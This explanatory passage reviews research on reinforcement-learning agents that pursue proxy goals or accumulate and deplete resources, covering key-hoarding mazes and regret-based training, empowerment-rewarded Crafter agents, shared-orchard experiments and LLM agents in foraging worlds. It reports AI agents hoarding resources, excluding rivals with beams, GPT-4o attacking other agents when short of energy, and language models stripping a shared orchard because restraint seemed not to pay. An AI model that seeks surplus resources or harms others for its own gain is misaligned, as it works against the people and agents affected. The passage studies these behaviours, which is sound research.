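Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one theorem about each approach. Both theorems concern levels that can reveal a proxy goal, which are levels where some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly earns substantially less reward than the best policy. The researchers scale an agent's total reward to between 0 and 1 and allow for training that stops within some small distance ε of the best result.

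The first theorem shows that standard training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly and does badly in a new environment. This can happen when training stops within ε of the best average reward and the share of revealing levels is no larger than ε. For example, suppose 1% of training levels are revealing and training stops within 0.01 of the best average reward. An agent could earn nothing on the revealing levels and still meet that threshold. If every level in the new environment is revealing, and pursuing the proxy goal lowers the reward by more than 0.5 on each, the agent's average reward there is more than 0.5 below the best possible. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such a policy.

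The second theorem covers minimax-regret training. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average reward is within ε of the best possible in any new mixture of the same levels. The agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy could in principle be optimal on all of them, with zero regret. A policy within ε of that has at most ε regret on every level, however rare the level was in training.

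This guarantee holds only if the adversary can find the revealing levels, the reward is correct on them, and the new environment contains no other kinds of level. It also limits only lost reward, not hoarding itself. At γ = 0.999, an agent that opens three chests at steps 48, 68 and 88 instead of 20, 40 and 60 has a regret of only about 0.08 chests, so minimax-regret training could leave its habit of collecting spare keys largely intact.

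### Results in Keys and Chests

Abdel Sadek and colleagues put 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in revealing levels. Each maze was 13 × 13 squares, and an episode ended after 128 steps or when the agent had opened as many chests as possible. They varied the share of revealing levels in training, trained each agent for 400 million steps, and tested it on revealing levels.

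Their most flexible adversary, ACCEL, keeps a collection of high-regret levels and slightly alters them to produce more. In the main experiments, it could move walls, keys and chests but couldn't change how many keys or chests there were. The researchers compared it with training on random levels. In the table, ACCEL uses exact regret, which a program calculated by finding the best possible result for each maze.

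| Share of revealing levels in training | Random levels | ACCEL with exact regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | over-collected keys | over-collected keys |
| 0.001% to 1% | over-collected keys | generalised correctly |
| About 10% | generalised correctly | generalised correctly |

With exact regret, ACCEL needed at most one revealing level in 100,000, the smallest nonzero share the researchers tested, while random training needed about one in ten. The share random training needs depends on the task. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by moving the coin in 2% of training levels.

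The researchers also recorded the average number of keys the agents were holding, which tests for hoarding more directly than reward does. Agents that earned less on the revealing levels tended to hold more keys. An average above three would indicate a surplus, since the levels had only three chests, but a lower average doesn't rule one out. For example, an agent that has opened two chests needs only one more key, so if it holds three, two are useless.

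Training entirely on revealing levels caused the opposite problem. Agents that had never seen a maze with scarce keys did worse when they had to find 3 keys among 10 chests. Designers therefore can't fix over-collection just by replacing one kind of level with the other.

### Where regret-based training failed

Calculating exact regret was practical only because the mazes were small. For each maze, the program had to check 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests, using rules written for this game. For most tasks, designers would have to estimate regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated it by subtracting the agent's current average reward from the highest reward it had ever earned on the same level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse in Keys and Chests than training on random levels.

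The estimate fails when the agent has never done well on a level. Suppose an agent has opened exactly one of the three chests on every attempt at a revealing maze. Its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is two chests. In an ordinary maze, it might average two chests but open three on a lucky attempt, which gives an estimated regret of one, so the adversary would choose the ordinary maze. Chests are scarce in the revealing mazes, so lucky attempts are less likely in the levels where the agent most needs to improve.

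Another variant let ACCEL change whether keys or chests were scarce. It could then fill its collection with levels that revealed the proxy goal, even if the original training set contained none. But the designers had specified exactly which feature to vary, so this is only weak evidence that an adversary could find an unknown proxy goal by itself.

Choosing the levels with the lowest reward, instead of the highest regret, failed. The adversary filled its collection with levels where the agent earned nothing, and the agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. In a related task with a single piece of cheese, for most of the training mixtures the researchers tried, about 80% of the adversary's levels were unsolvable. Choosing by regret avoids this problem because an unsolvable level has a regret of zero.

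Regret can still be a poor guide for the adversary when the agent can't see everything it needs to. In a maze with hidden keys, for instance, even the best policy will sometimes search in the wrong direction, so some regret is unavoidable. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues point out that the adversary may then keep choosing levels where the agent can't reduce its regret further, even if the agent could still improve on others. The Keys and Chests agents could see the whole maze, so hidden information doesn't explain ACCEL's failure there.

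### Whether later training removes the habit

Retraining on a new task doesn't necessarily remove an old proxy goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then retrained many of them to find a different object. When offered pairs of objects, the retrained agents were still drawn to features of the first goal, even if the second goal didn't share them.

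These agents couldn't hoard, because each episode ended when they reached the goal. But the results suggest why an attraction to keys might last. In this part of the study, the second stage of training included only the new goal object, so being drawn to the old one never reduced the agent's reward. The tree-cutting agent, by contrast, changed its behaviour after its mistake had eliminated nearly all its reward.

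If the same applies to keys, retraining an agent in mazes without keys should do little to stop it from hoarding them later. The new mazes would need to contain spare keys that reduce the agent's reward when collected. Brown and Young also found that reversing the order of the two stages could significantly change the final preferences when the two goals shared a feature. Researchers could test this with keys by training one group of agents with plentiful keys and then scarce keys, training another group in the opposite order, and comparing how many spare keys each group collects.

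## Accumulation and depletion in open-ended and shared worlds

In a maze with three chests, a fourth key is clearly useless. It's harder to say how much is enough in an open-ended world, where materials have many uses, or in a shared one, where an agent may lose whatever it leaves behind. Agents have gathered heavily in both kinds of world, but mostly because of their rewards or their competitors.

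### Rewarding agents for having options

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained agents in a fast version of Crafter, a survival game in which players collect materials, make tools and fight off enemies. The agents earned no points for any of this. Their reward was empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. In a state s, it is

E(s) = max I(Z; S₊ | s)

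Z is a skill, a way of behaving that the agent picks at random and then keeps to, and S₊ is a state it reaches later. I is the mutual information between them, which measures in bits how well an observer could identify the skill from the later state. The maximum is over the sets of skills the agent could learn. If an agent has eight equally likely skills that lead to eight recognisably different results, its empowerment is 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. Empowerment is zero if all the skills lead to the same result, as they do when the agent is dead, so this reward favours staying alive.

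Ji and colleagues trained two policies together. The first moves the agent to states with high estimated empowerment, and the second carries out skills from there. In each test, the first policy ran for 100 steps and the second for up to 900. The researchers trained five agents from different random starts and tested each in 128 new worlds. The agents gathered wood and saplings, built crafting tables and made tools such as pickaxes. On average, they completed seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that used no outside reward. Agents rewarded only for surviving did not learn the more complex crafting.

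The empowered agents were rewarded for gathering materials. Ji and colleagues measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory, the list of what it is carrying. They left out health and hunger because an agent rewarded for controlling those might learn skills such as lowering its own health. An agent with wood can reach more inventories than one with nothing, so collecting wood directly raises the reward.

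In their experiments with a simulated ant, the ant's behaviour depended on what its empowerment was measured over. When empowerment covered the positions and movements of both the ant and a ball, the ant walked to the middle of its arena, where it had the most room to move. When empowerment covered only the ball's position, the ant walked to the ball. Crafter agents might likewise gather much less if their empowerment were measured over something other than the inventory. These agents were rewarded directly for having options, whereas the power-seeking theorems concern agents that might gather resources as a means to some other goal.

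The experiment doesn't show whether gathering levelled off. Ji and colleagues report achievements and estimated empowerment, but not how many items the agents held over time or how many they could carry. An achievement records that an agent has collected wood, but not how much. The traces showing empowerment rising within an episode come from a single training run, and 100 steps is a short time to see whether gathering levels off.

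In theory, the incentive to gather should weaken as the number of distinguishable futures grows. Going from eight to 16 adds one bit, but going from 1,000 to 1,008 adds only about 0.01 bits. In the last fifth of training, the training method also limited the reward on any step of a skill to 10 bits, because it compared the agent's skill with 1,023 random alternatives (2¹⁰ = 1,024). But gathering used up only the agents' time, so an agent near this limit would have had little reason to stop unless it had something better to do. To test for hoarding, researchers could run the first policy for thousands of steps and count how many items the agent collects beyond what any recipe needs.

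### Why groups empty a shared orchard

In Crafter, each agent had a world to itself. When several agents gather from the same resource, they may exhaust it even if each would have conserved it when gathering alone.

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, gave an early demonstration with deep-learning agents. Each agent earned a point for every apple it collected. Apples grew back faster when there were more of them within two squares:

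| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 0 | 0% | never |

A lone agent learned to harvest sustainably on a small map, but groups on a larger map did not. The small map was small enough that an agent moving at random sometimes ate every apple. For about the first 900 episodes, the groups were too bad at finding apples to deplete the orchard. As they improved, the orchard collapsed. At the lowest point, they stripped it bare about halfway through the episode and collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they moved at random.

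The tree-cutting agent, acting alone, went through a similar collapse but later learned to leave trees standing. An agent in a group has less to gain from restraint. Suppose leaving an apple on the tree leads to three apples later, including the original. A lone agent should wait, because it gets all three. If 12 agents have an equal chance of getting each later apple, an agent that waits can expect only a quarter of an apple, even if the other 11 also leave the original alone, so it does better to eat now.

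### Keeping competitors out

The groups in Perolat and colleagues' experiment eventually recovered because agents removed one another from the game, not because they learned restraint. Each agent could fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps, with no direct gain or loss of points for either. From about episode 1,500, the agents used the beam more and more, first when apples were scarce and later even when there were plenty. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples had time to grow back, and the total harvest slightly exceeded its original level. When the researchers disabled the beam, agents often emptied the orchard before the episode ended.

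In another experiment, only one of 12 agents could use the beam. It learned to defend a small territory, kept a healthy stock of apples there and collected more than the other agents, which depleted most of the remaining map. Because it kept competitors out, it had the same reason to conserve apples as an agent living alone.

Exclusion can also make rewards very unequal. On maps with walled regions, rewards were less equal when the regions were easier to defend. On a map with one region richer than the rest, the first agent to learn to keep others out had an advantage that the others never overcame.

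### Sharing the reward

Designers can also change who benefits from restraint. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents with PPO in Commons Harvest, a newer version of the orchard. In some runs, each agent's reward included part of what the others earned. The sharing ratio is how much another agent's apple is worth to an agent, relative to one of its own. At 0, only its own apples count, and at 1, everyone's count equally.

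In the example with 12 agents, waiting gives the agent a quarter of an apple on average and gives the others 2.75 between them. At a ratio of 0.25, waiting is worth 0.25 + 0.25 × 2.75 = 0.94 apples to the agent, slightly less than eating now. At 0.5, it is worth 1.63, so the agent should wait if it can rely on the others to do the same.

The actual results also improved with sharing, though by different amounts on different maps. The table shows average returns on an open map and on a map with two rooms, each with a single entrance.

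| Sharing ratio | Open map | Two rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 71 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 191 |
| 0.5 | 283 | 311 |
| 0.75 | 393 | 323 |
| 1 | 420 | 338 |

A little reward sharing helped much more in the two rooms, where agents could keep others out, than on the open map. On the open map, agents trained on their own rewards left an average of 0.9 apples, compared with 23.7 for agents that shared rewards fully.

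Leaving more apples on the trees doesn't always improve the harvest, though. In a different set of runs, Guo and colleagues trained agents to favour the others' rewards over their own. These agents left 37.7 apples on the open map, but their return was only 255. They sometimes left apples for one another, which reduced the group's harvest.

A restrained group is also easy to exploit. On the open map, a single agent trained on its own reward greatly reduced the returns of agents trained on the shared reward, usually by taking the last apple in a patch. In the two rooms, more than one such agent was needed to seriously reduce the others' returns, because an agent that had emptied one room still had to find its way into the other.

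Agents can learn to harvest efficiently without causing a lasting collapse of the resource. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that the number of apples fell early in training, as agents learned to harvest efficiently, but later recovered and stayed stable until the end of each episode.

### Penalising the agent that takes the last apple

A third approach is to reward restraint directly. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) trained groups of ten agents in a similar orchard, with ten runs for each method. When agents were rewarded only for apples, their average return reached about 67 early in training, then fell to about 50 as they learned to deplete the orchard.

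Other groups also had reputations. An agent's reputation fell when another saw it eat one of the last two apples in view, and rose when another saw it standing next to such an apple without eating it. It also fell if no apples were in view, or if the agent fired its beam at an agent in good standing. Reputations ranged from −1 to 1, and each agent received its own reputation as extra reward on every step. Average returns from apples alone then rose above 110.

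The increase was large, but so was the incentive, since a perfect reputation was worth as much on each step as eating an apple. The reputation rule specifically rewarded agents for leaving the last apples, although Wu describes them as learning cooperation without anyone prescribing it. The agents still had to learn how to earn a good reputation, and they collected more apples in the process.

Reputations helped even when agents relied only on what they had seen themselves. When all agents shared their opinions, the harvest was largest and lasted longest, but rewards were less equal. Wu suggests that everyone then knew which agents had bad reputations and often targeted them with the beam.

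### Depletion without hoarding

Like the tree-cutting agent, these agents over-harvested but did not hoard, so an empty orchard does not by itself show that agents will always seek more.

Competition can lead agents to empty an orchard even if each would harvest sustainably alone. A researcher can check for this by removing the competitors and testing the same trained agent on the same map. If it still strips the trees, it may have learned a habit that suited a crowded orchard, so the researcher should continue training it alone. If it still empties the orchard after enough further training, its behaviour needs another explanation, such as heavy discounting or a failure to learn how apples grow back.

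If agents were able to store apples, competition could also lead to real stockpiling, because other agents would take any apples left behind. Whether that was hoarding would still depend on the reward rule.

### An economy where work has a cost

In the orchards, gathering cost the agents little except time. The simulated economy that Zheng and colleagues (2020) describe in *The AI Economist* gives them a reason to stop even when resources remain. Agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. Money brings diminishing returns, and work reduces the reward:

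utility = (x^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η) − labour

Here x is the agent's money and η controls how quickly extra money loses value. The 2021 version of *The AI Economist* sets η at 0.23, so an extra coin adds about 0.59 to the utility of an agent with ten coins and 0.20 to that of one with 1,000. Each move or act of gathering lowers utility by 0.21, each trade by 0.05, and each house built by 2.1. A house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill.

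Under these settings, the best stopping point depends heavily on how much an agent earns per house. Suppose a house requires ten moves, two acts of gathering and one of building, for a total labour of 4.62. An agent that starts with no money and earns ten coins per house should stop after three houses, because the third adds 4.78 to the value of its money and the fourth would add only 4.42. An agent that earns 30 coins per house should build about 114. Tripling the pay makes the optimal amount of money more than 100 times larger because the value of an extra coin falls slowly.

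The calculation leaves out trade, taxes and the end of the episode. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) explains that agents with little building skill learned to gather materials and sell them, while skilled builders learned that buying them was more profitable. A builder may therefore stop collecting wood long before it has enough money, and still be accumulating more. In this economy, the clearest sign of hoarding would be a stock of wood and stone that an agent could no longer sell or use, since only money raises its utility.

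### Language models looking for energy

Researchers have also put language models into foraging worlds without training them there. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, used a world modelled on Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents compete for resources. Agents used two units of energy to move and one to stay still. Each energy source gave 50 units, and an agent that ran out of energy died. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive or gather energy.

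In tests with a single agent, GPT-4.1 gained nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps, although moving on every step would have used only 400. This apparent surplus is hard to judge because the prompt didn't mention when the simulation would end, and there was no reward from which to calculate how large a reserve would be useful.

The result also depended on the map's format. Models gathered two to three times as much energy when they received a list of relative coordinates as when they saw the same surroundings drawn in text characters. A model may therefore gather little because it reads the map poorly.

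In a larger experiment, agents could also reproduce, share energy and attack one another, with the population capped at 60. Once energy was abundant and the population had reached its limit, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stayed where they were, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Masumori and Ikegami don't report how much surplus energy each agent went on to collect, so the exploration doesn't show that GPT-4o agents kept gathering energy.

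The agents' written explanations are a poor substitute for that measurement. One agent had 343 units of energy and could see ten energy sources. It wrote that it was prioritising systematic energy accumulation, but chose to stay where it was.

This is weaker evidence about learned gathering than the experiments with agents trained in their test worlds provide. The language models hadn't learned from reward in this world, so their behaviour can't show what a particular foraging reward produces. They had learned from huge amounts of human writing, which often describes people storing food, fearing hunger and competing for supplies. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models absorbed survival strategies from such text.

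The wording of the prompt could also change a model's behaviour. When two agents were short of energy and had no source nearby, GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials. Adding a sentence that called it a player in a simulation game reduced this to 17%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the original attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, but the drop fits at least as well with a model that responds to the kind of story the prompt suggests.

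### Current models in the orchard

More recently, *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, an explicit score to maximise in a version of Commons Harvest. Apples had different colours and ripened over time, and the models had to discover how many points each kind was worth. Teams of five copies of the same model played five trials of up to 400 steps on each of three maps, keeping notes from one trial to the next.

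Every team exhausted the orchard in every trial, even though the instructions said that a patch eaten bare would produce nothing for the rest of the trial. The instructions also told each model that only its own points counted.

Claude Opus 5.5 kept the orchard alive much longer than the other models did and averaged 13.5 points per agent, compared with their 8.3 to 10.2. It waited for apples to grow back and took 72% of them at their most valuable stage. The other models took 35% to 52% at that stage and ate many apples too early. Opus 5.5's orchards lasted longest in the second trial and died sooner in later trials. From the third trial on, nearly all its agents had noted that restraint didn't benefit them because others would strip the patches anyway.

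The same thing happened faster when Opus 5.5 played against four different models. Its score fell to about theirs, and the orchard ran out as quickly as it did for those models' teams. In one note, Opus 5.5 wrote that "apples held back mostly go to others."

In a separate test, Guo and colleagues told some copies of GPT-6-Luna to care about the group and others to care only about their own score. The incentives favoured selfish play, since a selfish copy earned more than a cooperative one would have in its place, however many of the other players cared about the group.

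These models were also trained on human text, including many accounts of overfishing and overgrazing, so as evidence about learned gathering, the experiment has the same limits. Even so, the models' notes and the scoring rule both suggest that competition was a major reason for the depletion. Guo and colleagues didn't test a model alone in the orchard, which would show whether it could keep the apples growing without competitors.
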